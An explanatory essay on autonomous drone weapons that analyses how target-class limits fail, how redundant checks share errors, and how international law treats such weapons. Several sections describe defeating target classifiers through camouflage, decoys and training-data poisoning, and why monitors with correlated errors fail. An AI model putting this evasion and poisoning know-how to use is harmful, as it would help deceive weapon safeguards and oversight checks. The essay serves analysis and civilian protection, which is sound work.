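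Keeping the limit secret would help only for a while. An opponent can read about a weapon in its maker's brochures, capture one that failed to explode, or notice which vehicles the drones ignore. Haun writes that in Kosovo the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days.

Suppose the crews of ten of the 20 armored vehicles hide them in barns and move their weapons onto 20 of the area's 200 pickup trucks. The drone's limit still permits it to attack only armored vehicles, so it can't legitimately attack the pickups that carry weapons. The drone now makes nine correct matches and 20 wrong ones, which lowers the share of correct matches to 31 percent.

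The commander's superiors will then hear that the limit protects the enemy. They may widen it to "armored vehicles and pickup trucks." If the classifier finds 90 percent of pickups, it will match 180, of which only 18 carry weapons. With the nine armored vehicles and 18 mislabeled vehicles of other kinds, the drone has 207 matches. Only 27 of them, or 13 percent, are vehicles the commander means to attack.

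Better recognition would not fix this. The classifier correctly identified the 162 civilian pickups among the matches as pickup trucks, and if it found every pickup in the area, the number of civilian matches would rise to 180. When fighters and farmers drive the same vehicles, vehicle type no longer distinguishes them, so the official has to rely on something else, such as what a particular truck is doing or carrying.

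One of Haun's missions shows how dangerous a broad target class can be. A US radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles near Pristina. Haun flew over to look and found a column of refugees. The column would have matched the target class of a weapon authorized to attack "vehicles in convoy."

Officials can also keep the narrow class and leave the pickups to weapons that a person aims. This is a military disadvantage, but the opponent is also weaker with pickups, which have no armor or large guns. Haun points out that the Serbs could easily do without their tanks because no NATO ground force was there to fight them. Against an advancing army, they would have had to bring the tanks out, and a limit to armored vehicles would have covered the most important targets.

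### Tampering with the training data

Camouflage and decoys change the image the camera captures. Someone with access to the data or the software could instead change how the classifier responds to an ordinary image. Anyone who can add, remove or relabel enough of the training images has some influence over what counts as the class in the commander's authorization, and the signature will still be valid.

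Crude tampering lowers overall accuracy, and a good test will probably reveal it. More selective tampering ties a wrong label to a particular feature, so the classifier works normally until that feature appears. Tests that don't include the feature won't reveal the tampering. Most published demonstrations come from laboratories, so the size of the risk for weapons is hard to estimate. The risk is greatest when designers start from a public model or collect pictures from sources they don't control.

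An opponent may also corrupt the training data without access to it or the classifier. If analysts label a picture of a convincing dummy as "tank" and add it to the training set, the next version of the classifier will be more likely to identify dummies as tanks, and the weapon will be more likely to attack them.

Designers can reduce these risks by recording where each image came from, restricting who may label it, and testing every new version on images that a separate group collected. But such precautions are harder to keep when updates must be fast. Moore wanted troops to be able to label new pictures themselves and have a model retrained when an opponent changed tactics. Moore said that if an update takes six months, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day. Letting troops label the pictures would shorten that delay, but it would give many more people a way to change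 what the weapon attacks, by mistake or on purpose.

### Hardened training, more sensors and the cost of camouflage

Designers can include correctly labeled images of camouflaged vehicles in the training data so that the classifier learns to recognize them. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports tests of this approach, though for detecting people rather than vehicles. A detector trained this way kept an average precision of 63 percent against a clothing pattern designed for the undefended version. When the researchers designed new patterns against each defended detector, average precision fell below 7 percent for every defense they tried.

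Hardened training is therefore useful against an enemy who has to guess how the classifier works, but much less useful against one who has a copy of it. Drones that search for tanks will sometimes crash intact on the enemy's side of the front, so an armed force that relies on hardened training should assume that the enemy will get a copy, and plan to replace the classifier when that happens.

Teaching a classifier that a shapeless, netted mound may be a tank could also make it more likely to mistake other mounds, such as covered haystacks, for tanks. The commander therefore needs to know how hardening changed both the share of tanks found and the share of other vehicles mislabeled as tanks. Suppose hardening restored the first from 30 percent to 80 but raised the second from 1 percent to 4. Among 20 tanks and 2,000 other vehicles, the drone would have 16 correct matches and 80 wrong ones.

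More sensors make deception harder because each one measures something different. Paint changes a tank's color but does little to its engine heat or radar echo. A plywood tank looks right from above but has no engine heat, unless somebody puts a heater in it. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said of American decoys in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 is no longer enough, The War Zone reported. He said a convincing decoy also has to copy the real aircraft's signature and the activity around it.

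Whether the sensors help against camouflage or decoys depends on how the software combines them. Suppose camouflage cuts the visible-light camera's detection rate to 30 percent while an infrared camera still finds 90 percent of the tanks, and the two err independently. If the software accepts a match from either camera, the drone finds 93 percent of the camouflaged tanks, but a decoy has to resemble a tank on only one camera. If the software requires a match from both, it no longer identifies an unheated plywood decoy as a tank, but the drone finds only 27 percent of the camouflaged tanks. The second rule is clearly better for protecting civilians. However, it also lets an opponent hide a tank by defeating whichever sensor is easier to defeat, so commanders who need to stop tanks will feel some pressure to choose the first.

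Camouflage also has practical drawbacks. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that patterns designed without practical constraints hid vehicles very effectively from overhead cameras, while patterns that crews could more easily apply worked less well. Changing the vehicle's outline as well made up most of the difference, but an army would have to build and carry the extra parts. Fang and colleagues matched their camouflage to each vehicle's immediate surroundings, so it would need repainting whenever the vehicle moved.

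How well camouflage fools a detector also depends on its colors. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which researchers from Germany's Fraunhofer institute presented at a military conference, describes patterns that resemble ordinary army camouflage. In digital tests on images of people, the patterns lowered average precision from 59–70 to 26–29 and worked on four generations of detector. When the researchers kept the shapes but used a different set of colors, the effect largely disappeared. Small changes to a single color weakened the effect less. The researchers have not yet tried the patterns on real cloth, where sun, mud and cheap dye would shift the colors.

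These costs make it unlikely that every truck and tank on a front will soon carry a computer-designed pattern. They matter much less for nets, tarpaulins, branches and old tires, which armies already have and can rearrange overnight. Crews can also learn by trial and error, since they will see which of their vehicles the drones hit. The drone's designers get less feedback from the tanks it misses, because a drone that records no match may send back no evidence that a tank was there.

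## Ways to check the target class independently

Suppose the drone may attack a vehicle only if a second check also labels it armored. Like the onboard classifier, the second check finds 90 percent of armored vehicles and mislabels 1 percent of the others. In the area with 20 armored vehicles and 2,000 others, the classifier alone makes 18 correct matches and 20 wrong ones. If the two checks err independently, 16.2 correct matches and 0.2 wrong ones remain on average. The share of matches that are correct rises from 47 to 99 percent, but the drone misses about two more armored vehicles.

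Running the same model again on the same picture as the second check returns the same answers, so all 20 wrong matches remain. Some large models produce partly random output, but their errors still tend to recur. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports a test in which models had to follow paths in a picture and list eight colors in order. When two runs of a model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong list in 42 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model.

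### Calculating common-cause failure

Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes because some of their errors have a common cause. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives the example of two pressure sensors on one pipe connection. Both sensors work, but neither registers the high pressure because dirt has plugged the connection. For two target checks, the common cause might be fog, or a front loader that looks like a gun turret.

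Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of each check's errors that come from a cause affecting both. If each check mislabels a fraction f of unarmored vehicles, then:

chance that both mislabel a vehicle = βf + ((1 − β)f)²

The first term covers the shared errors, and the second covers separate errors that happen to coincide. With f at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 2.2 wrong matches among the 2,000 vehicles, 2.0 of them from shared errors. A third check with the same weakness would hardly help, because in this model a common cause defeats every check at once.

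The table applies the same β to missed armored vehicles, so the number of correct matches also changes slightly.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 0.2 | 99% |
| 10% | 16.4 | 2.2 | 88% |
| 30% | 16.7 | 6.1 | 73% |
| 60% | 17.2 | 12.0 | 59% |
| All | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β, the fraction of failures that redundant units share. For sensors, it gives values between 1 and 10 percent. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the checklist's questions are ambiguous and its scores unexplained. The checklist was also written for equipment such as pressure sensors, and two image classifiers can share a much larger fraction of their errors.

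### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate people would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, under instructions not to discuss it with each other. The program, a simplified part of an anti-missile system, read radar echoes and decided whether they came from a threat that called for launching an interceptor.

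Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Two or more versions of the program failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight versions failed together. Students at different universities still made the same mistakes, and they had named much the same parts of the problem as difficult. For instance, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer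 allowed for only one of the two angles at which they do.

Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that a system built from multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless.

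Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Their 48 programs, in three programming languages, produced 429 coincident failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. In each remaining failure, at least two of the three programs failed together.

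### A second model on the same images

A second image model is easy to add if the drone has spare computing power. It can correct some of the first model's mistakes, but it adds no new measurement of the vehicle.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on small photographs. They measured the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks were trained on the same pictures, even if their architectures differed. Training each network on its own pictures lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs. When errors are rare, the correlation has almost the same effect as β, so a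 value of 0.6 would leave about 12 wrong matches in the commander's area.

Those networks were simple and made many mistakes, so the figure is only a rough guide. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) found in a driving simulator that the choice of architecture mattered more. Counting both missed objects and false alarms, a detector from the widely used YOLO family was wrong on 19 percent of objects on average. That detector and another YOLO model were both wrong on 15 percent, but when it was paired with FCOS, which has a different architecture, both were wrong on 8 percent.

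Sometimes no choice of model helps because the picture doesn't contain enough information. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) tested ten architectures on an aerial image of farmland that recorded about 200 wavelengths of light. All ten mislabeled the same 1,156 of about 39,000 test pixels. In the one run examined in detail, most of these errors confused the same two types of land cover. *RBT4DNN* (2025) reports that three photograph classifiers shared 36 percent of their 932 failures. A likely cause was that some pictures showed two prominent objects, such as a moth on a daisy, and the classifiers named the flower. A weapon's classifier might make the same kind of error when a tractor is parked beside a wrecked tank.

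Adding more models brings diminishing returns. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) calculated that 17 models that answer questions about images were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. Their errors correlated at 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models share more of their errors, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with growing capability in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. If this also holds for target classifiers, better models will make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

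A second model with a different architecture and different training images is still worth having, although camouflage that works on several detectors could defeat both. The commander needs to know how many of the first model's wrong matches the second one rejects in tests. Establishing this for a very low error rate takes a lot of testing. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving two networks sufficiently independent takes about as many test cases as proving the whole system safe directly. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion earlier about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

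### A second kind of sensor

An infrared camera or a radar can expose decoys and catch some of the classifier's accidental mistakes, but it adds weight and cost to an expendable drone.

How much a second sensor helps depends on what the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier wrongly matches 20 objects to the target class, and 15 of them are tractors and harvesters with their engines running, a heat sensor will find a hot engine in all 15. It can reject at most the other five, however accurately it measures heat. A radar that measures shape might reject more of the tractors, but a large tracked harvester could pass that test too.

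A second camera of the same kind adds much less. Nagao and Machida placed another camera 30 centimeters to the side of the first and ran the same detector on both views. The detector got about 15 percent of objects wrong in both, hardly better than with a second YOLO model on one view. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing networks three-dimensional digits from up to five directions. This reduced the overlap in errors more efficiently than their other methods, though the errors were still not independent.

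*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that different sensors can still fail together through faults in the software or calibration that connects them. Suppose the drone's two cameras are slightly out of alignment. The infrared camera detects heat from a tank's engine, and the software assigns that heat to a cold tractor parked five meters away. The visible-light classifier has already mislabeled the tractor as a tank, so the two sensors appear to confirm each other, even though both work.

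### Identification from outside the weapon

The drone could also use outside information about a vehicle, such as a transponder signal from a friendly vehicle or an aid agency's report of where its convoys are. Neither source depends on the vehicle's shape or heat, so the classifier's mistakes about those do not affect either source.

Such identification works best as a veto. If 100 of the 2,000 other vehicles carry a transponder and the classifier mislabels them at the usual 1 percent rate, the veto removes one of the 20 wrong matches. The other 19 are unregistered vehicles. A missing reply is weak evidence that a vehicle is hostile, because most farmers have no transponder and a friendly force's transponder can fail, as the British Tornado's did in 2003.

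Some people would also rather not broadcast their position. An opponent could use a convoy's signal to find the convoy, or copy the signal to protect a tank.

A scout or another aircraft can supply positive evidence of the target's class, for example by reporting four tanks in a particular wood. The report is independent of the drone's classifier if it came from someone who watched the tanks drive in, but not if the other aircraft uses the same classifier and sends only the label. The report also goes out of date quickly, because the tanks may leave and a forestry crew may arrive before the drone gets there.

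### Human confirmation

An operator may know things that the picture doesn't show, such as that the harvest began this week. If the operator reviews all 38 matches, approves 95 percent of the armored vehicles and rejects 90 percent of the others, about 17 correct matches and two wrong ones remain. Human review requires a video link, which jamming can cut, and enough time for the operator to look properly.

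People and vision models make partly different mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025) compares their mistakes on distorted photographs using error consistency, which is 0 when the errors overlap no more than expected by chance and 1 when they overlap completely. The values ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. If a person and a classifier each mislabeled 1 percent of the vehicles, error consistency in that range would leave roughly three to nine wrong matches, fewer than the 12 for two networks with a correlation of 0.6. However, distorted photographs are only a stand-in for drone video.

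*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that the errors of convolutional networks, the type behind many fast detectors, generally overlapped least with people's errors. A person may therefore be a more independent check on such a detector than on a large vision-language model. People shared fewer wrong answers with each other when images were severely distorted, so a second reviewer might help most when the image is bad.

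An operator's approval doesn't prove that a target belongs to the permitted class. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. Human operators made most of those misidentifications. This doesn't show that software would have done better, since people were making most of the identifications.

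The operator's judgment is less independent if the classifier has already drawn a box around a tractor on the screen and marked it "armored vehicle, 0.94." It would be better for the operator to label the object before seeing the classifier's label. Supervisors could also mix in pictures of known tractors and count how many the operator approves as targets, much as some airports test baggage screeners with artificial images of weapons. Without such a test, a commander has no measured error rate for the human check.

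### Holding fire when unsure

A disagreement between two checks can trigger a safer response even when nobody knows which check is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected the slat and flap controls, and backup procedures allowed a safe landing.

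For the drone, the equivalent is to hold fire. That protects the people around a doubtful target, but the drone then needs a safe way to end its flight while still carrying a live warhead. Holding fire is also a military disadvantage if the doubtful object is a tank about to shell a village.

Requiring more checks to agree lets more tanks escape. If five independent checks each find 90 percent of armored vehicles, all five would agree on only 59 percent of them, or about 12 of the 20. Nagao and Machida found a similar effect in the simulator, where average precision fell from 52 for one detector to 41 when all five had to agree.

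Refusal also fails when the software is confidently wrong, like the classifier that scored a harvester at 0.94. A second model may make the same mistake. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their photographs by the combined confidence of two networks. Even when the networks had separate training data and different architectures, their errors correlated at 0.95 or more in the most confident quarter of the photographs, but at only 0.23 in the least confident eighth. Agreement between the networks was therefore weakest as evidence where their confidence was highest, which is also where a weapon would be most likely to fire.

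### Runtime assurance

Engineers use runtime assurance when a controller is too complex to verify. They add a simple backup action and a small monitor that they can verify. The monitor reads a few instruments many times a second and predicts whether the system is about to cross a boundary. If so, it takes control from the complex software and starts the backup action. A related system on the F-16 fighter compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground.

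Suppose the drone must stay above 100 meters until it has permission to attack. It is descending at 20 meters per second and needs two seconds to level out, so it can lose up to 40 meters after the backup action begins. The monitor must therefore intervene at 140 meters. Engineers can prove that this rule works whatever the complex software does, provided the altimeter is accurate and the drone can level out in two seconds. They can write a similar rule to keep the drone inside its permitted area.

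No instrument measures a target's class, such as whether a vehicle is armored, so the monitor would need a classifier, which engineers can't verify in this way.

A monitor can still enforce simple physical limits, such as a minimum width. Many tanks and tracked troop carriers are about three meters wide, while most cars are around two meters or less. The monitor could therefore measure a target's width with a laser and block attacks on anything narrower than 2.5 meters. This would prevent attacks on nearly all cars, but also on some light armored vehicles. If most of the 20 wrong matches are wide farm machines, as seems likely, the limit would block only a few of the 20.

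### Limits on area, time and number

If none of these checks is good enough, officials can limit the weapon's opportunities for error. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining restrictions on the weapon's task, area and duration with control of the environment and human supervision. Controlling the environment can mean keeping civilians out of the area during the mission.

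The classifier mislabels more vehicles on a longer mission because traffic keeps moving. If 500 new vehicles enter the area every hour, it will mislabel about ten more in two hours, but only two or three more in half an hour. A short mission also gives the armored vehicles less time to leave.

The US Defense Department faced this problem with LOCAAS, an experimental weapon it developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt missile launchers. According to CNAS, LOCAAS could search 62 square miles and destroy any object that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but officials never fielded it because they judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. A data link to an operator could have addressed this risk, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

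A limit on the number of attacks caps the harm even if the area is full of tractors, but it doesn't make any one attack more likely to hit a correct target. With 18 correct matches and 20 wrong ones, three attacks on randomly chosen matches will hit an average of 1.6 wrong vehicles, while attacking all 38 will hit all 20.

A limit on the number of attacks has to cover the whole fleet, not each drone separately. If every drone carries the same classifier, they will all mistake the same model of livestock trailer for an armored vehicle, and 30 drones with one warhead each could destroy 30 trailers. If the fleet's authorization instead lapses after three attacks and is renewed only once someone has examined the results, the drones can destroy three trailers before a person can notice the error. This works only if someone can tell what the drones hit.

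### Tying permission to a tested version

The error rates in these calculations apply to one version of the classifier, and an update can change them. Suppose a new version finds 92 percent of armored vehicles instead of 90, but mislabels 2 percent of other vehicles instead of 1. In a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy rises from 94.5 to 95 percent, and the designers might reasonably call it an improvement. In the commander's area, correct matches rise from 18 to 18.4 on average, while wrong ones double from 20 to 40.

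An authorization can prevent unnoticed changes to the target class by naming one tested version of the software. The testers compute a digital fingerprint of that version, a number that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the files. The fingerprint has to cover the model, the threshold, the list of labels and the software that prepares the images, because a change to any of them can change what the drone attacks. The signed authorization contains the fingerprint, the measured error rates and the test conditions. Before launch, the drone computes the fingerprint of its own software, and if the two differ, the authorization is void.

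The register proposed by Blycha and colleagues uses such fingerprints, but a commander cannot judge from a fingerprint alone how well the software works. If the error rates are listed beside it, the commander can use them and the expected traffic to estimate the number of wrong matches. The commander can also see that the rates may not apply if the test took place in summer and the mission is in snow.

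A new version takes time to approve, because it generally needs thousands of new trials and perhaps a legal review. Meanwhile the drones fly with the old version, which the opponent may already have learned to deceive. Officials could approve several versions in advance, such as one for summer and one for snow, but they can't approve a response to camouflage that nobody has seen yet.

If the drone relies on two models, the authorization should name both and state how often they err together. Designers might replace the second model with a more accurate one trained on the same pictures as the first. Each model would pass its own test, but more wrong matches could get past both.

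Tying the permission to a version does not prevent errors in the version the official approved. If that version misclassifies a certain harvester as an armored vehicle, every drone will pass the fingerprint check and make the same mistake.

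## What international law and military policy require of limits on target types

A commander who knows a classifier's tested error rates must still decide whether the law allows the mission. Under the basic rule of distinction, armed forces may attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

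Article 57 of the Protocol also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. The United States and Turkey never joined the Protocol, but Sari counts this duty of target verification as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

### Whether a class can be a "specific military objective"

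The Protocol also prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. An authorization to attack "armored vehicles" in a certain area for two hours names a class, and lawyers disagree about whether a class is specific enough.

The case for accepting a class is that if every tank in the area is a lawful target, it shouldn't matter legally which one the drone finds. Older texts give this some support. In 1958 the ICRC published draft rules with a commentary suggesting that planners should make sure a target belonged to a category of generally recognized military importance.

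But the same draft required planners to identify the target itself. Sari argues that verification has always concerned the particular object that someone is about to hit. A planner can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari also cites the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo. The judges did not accept that the kind of zone in which an attack took place made it lawful, and looked at who the victims were in each incident. By the same reasoning, a commander could not justify the strike on the tractor by showing that the district was full of tanks.

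Sari's reading fits the treaty's wording better. It doesn't make authorization by class unlawful, but somebody or something still has to establish that each object belongs to the class. Sari cites a stricter view from Moyes, who argued in a 2016 paper for an ICRC meeting that a person has to apply legal judgment to the specific objective at the time of the attack, and that programming a machine to do this gives up human responsibility for applying the law.

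### Four elements of verification and two kinds of weapon

Sari divides target verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object counts as a military objective (legal characterization), and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the attacker has verified (individuation).

In a planned NATO strike, different people carry out these elements at different times. Analysts find a possible target and build a file on it, others check the quality of the intelligence, and lawyers and commanders decide whether the target is lawful. They all work with a description of the target, sometimes weeks before the attack. Just before the strike, the crew must confirm that the object in view is the one in the file, a step called positive identification. Sari concludes that the attackers have not fully met the duty until they complete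 this step.

Sari then works out how people and machines would share the four elements in two configurations modeled on real weapons. The first is based on the Harpy, which hunts radars. The second is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael that recognizes targets with a camera and learned patterns. An operator normally assigns each SPICE-250 its own target, but Sari assumes that the weapon searches an area for mobile air-defense systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions are unknown, ranks the ones it finds and chooses among them.

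| Element | Weapon modeled on the Harpy | Weapon modeled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People choose the area; the weapon detects radar pulses | People choose the area; the weapon's camera detects vehicles |
| Assessing reliability | The weapon compares the pulses with its library, to a level of certainty set in advance | The weapon compares the image with learned patterns, to a level of certainty set in advance |
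| Legal characterization | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon matches a radar and strikes at once | The weapon picks one vehicle and has to keep track of it until it strikes |

The second weapon does more of the verification, and with weaker evidence. Sari notes that the Harpy confirms its target by the feature that defines the class, a hostile radar's emission, while the second weapon relies on learned features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. This slightly overstates the strength of the Harpy's evidence, since two armies can use the same model of radar. The infrared drone in the running example is much closer to the second weapon.

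Rafael also says its weapon learns the characteristics of its targets. Sari warns that if a weapon adjusted its own target profile or threshold, it would be hard to tell whether it was still applying the operator's legal characterization or making a new one.

In both configurations, people can decide before launch that tanks or hostile radars are military objectives, but they can't confirm that a particular object is a tank or a hostile radar, because the weapon hasn't found it yet. Sari therefore concludes that nobody can completely fulfil the duty to verify targets when activating an autonomous weapon. The duty continues during the flight, and the weapon has to carry out the last part of the verification.

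Other duties continue with it. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For a tank in an empty field there may be nothing to weigh, but for a tank beside an occupied farmhouse there is a great deal, and the label "armored vehicle" is the same in both cases. Sari sees three ways to deal with this:

- The drone can send what it sees to a person, who makes the assessment. This takes time and a working link.
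- The drone can make the assessment itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI systems.
- The drone can break off whenever it detects a possible danger to civilians. This demands less of the software but rules out many attacks.

The third option needs another recognition system, one that detects farmhouses and people, and that system will also have an error rate.

### The ICRC's test of every possible strike

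In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC reaches a different conclusion about timing. It holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate that decision to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must make the whole assessment beforehand. The commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever object triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The assessment must also allow for foreseeable changes, such as traffic after a road reopens. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits, which reduce the number of outcomes a commander must consider.

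Sari objects that the line between technical and legal work is unclear. When a weapon matches an image to a stored profile, it gathers information and assesses how reliable that information is, and both are parts of the legal duty. Sari's main objection is that a commander can't classify an object that nobody has found. Anyone who insists that only people may make these determinations has to accept that no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept this, but the ICRC and most governments don't.

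The ICRC has a good answer in simple cases. If reconnaissance finds three vessels in a closed stretch of sea, all enemy warships, the commander has checked everything the weapon could hit, even without knowing which ship it will strike. But this case is close to the preselected formation that the chair of the UN group excluded from the definition of an autonomous weapon. Once other vessels can enter the area, the commander can only estimate what the weapon will find.

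The original two-hour mission fails the ICRC's test because more than half of the drone's matches would be wrong. It should also fail Sari's test, because a commander may leave the last step to the drone only if the drone can do it well enough.

The two approaches differ when the area is smaller and the drone makes 18 correct matches and two wrong ones. The ICRC would still want tighter limits, because two of the foreseeable strikes would hit civilian vehicles. Sari's answer would depend on how much certainty the law demands and whether a person could feasibly do better.

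### How certain an attacker has to be

A strike on a civilian object does not always violate the rule of distinction, though critics of autonomous weapons sometimes treat it as if it does. In the negotiations that produced the Protocol, one ICRC proposal would have required planners to "ensure" that they had duly identified their targets as military objectives. Britain objected that this duty was absolute and unrealistic, and the conference instead required planners to do everything "feasible." A pilot who takes reasonable care and still hits the wrong vehicle has not necessarily broken the law. A rule that no drone may ever mistake a tractor for a tank would hold drones to a standard that the drafters rejected for people. The ICRC's demand that commanders ensure the legality of every possible strike comes close to the rejected wording.

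Defenders of these weapons also point out that Article 57 doesn't specify who or what must carry out the checks. William Boothby, a specialist in targeting law whom Sari cites, calls the provision "agnostic" on this. Damian Copeland, another lawyer, replies that some rules use words such as "doubt," which imply a human mind. The Protocol, for example, gives civilians and civilian objects the benefit of the doubt. Sari answers that this rule sets out what must happen when the evidence is too weak, and that a weapon can comply by holding fire whenever its confidence is below a set level.

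That answer works only if the weapon's confidence score reflects its chance of being right. The combine harvester that scored 0.94 as an armored vehicle would pass almost any such test, even though a person looking at the same picture would have had plenty of doubt.

The word "feasible" can also make the duty stricter. Sari accepts that, other things being equal, the law requires people to be involved if they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine. A commander who could keep a video link open and have someone look at each match may therefore breach the duty by not doing so, even if the classifier is quite good. If waiting for that check would let the tank escape or open fire, the commander has a better case for leaving the decision to the drone.

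Governments also differ on how sure an attacker must be. Sari lists several of their standards:

- Norway permits an attack only if it is more likely than not that the target is lawful.
- France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty.
- Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial.
- The United States requires an honest belief in good faith, which mere speculation can't support.

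An ICRC commentary goes further and tells planners to seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic. Sari thinks a fixed standard is a mistake, because the certainty an attacker needs should depend on the military advantage and on the harm an error would cause.

These standards were written for judgments about single targets, and none of them sets an error rate for software, but the drone's results can still be compared with Norway's standard. In the original mission, 47 percent of matches are correct. A match is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and an attack based on the match alone would fail Norway's standard. With the stricter threshold, 88 percent are correct, which meets Norway's standard, though it is debatable whether it amounts to reasonable certainty. With camouflage and decoys, only 11 percent of matches are armored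 vehicles, which would fail all of these standards if the commander knew about the deception.

The drone is therefore unacceptable in the original mission, even if some errors are allowed. A commander who knows that about half of the matches will be wrong can foresee the strikes on civilian vehicles, and can't later call them unlucky exceptions to a careful procedure.

### Military objectives by nature

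The ICRC wants a new treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, and they can lose that status quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A commander might be right about every bus in the area when authorizing attacks on such buses, and the weapon could still hit one full of civilians an hour later.

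A tank is much less likely than a bus to change status during a two-hour mission, so limiting targets to objects like tanks makes the assessment before launch more reliable. This matters a lot to the ICRC because it wants commanders to complete the assessment at that point. The limit also excludes the classes that would be hardest to identify with a sensor. A classifier can be trained to recognize the shape of a tank, but a camera image doesn't show that a bus is going to pick up soldiers.

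Under this restriction, commanders could not respond to fighters in pickup trucks by adding "pickup trucks" to the drone's permitted class. This is a military disadvantage, but it considerably benefits civilians who drive pickups.

On an autonomous weapon, the onboard classifier has to apply the restriction in the field. In Sari's example, the rule permits an attack on the rocket launcher, but the weapon has to distinguish it from the lorry. Replacing "armored vehicles" with "military objectives by nature" in the commander's authorization would exclude the vans that carry cash for banks, but the tractors would still score above the classifier's threshold.

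Even a correctly recognized target may be unlawful to attack. Destroying a tank in a museum or a wreck beside the road may offer no military advantage, and a tank's crew may be trying to surrender. The ICRC fairly describes the risk of hitting a civilian object as significantly lower under its proposal. Limits on area and traffic would have to address much of the remaining risk.

### The UN texts on types of targets

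The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) called for limits on types of targets in its 2023 report. From 2024 it worked from a running draft, and the December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), included two measures on target types. Under the first, states should make sure that those responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Under the second, states should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects."

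Under the first measure, each state would set its own limit. It could choose "tanks," or something as broad as "vehicles," as long as it could still anticipate and control the effects. The ICRC cared most about the second measure, which it describes as a restriction to military objectives by nature. The December wording was less clear, since "military objects" might also include a bus that an army was using.

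The December draft listed five measures for human judgment and control. Paragraph 36 of the August 2026 draft listed four, and the restriction to military objects was gone. The ICRC asked governments to keep those four and add a restriction to military objectives by nature. It also proposed a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

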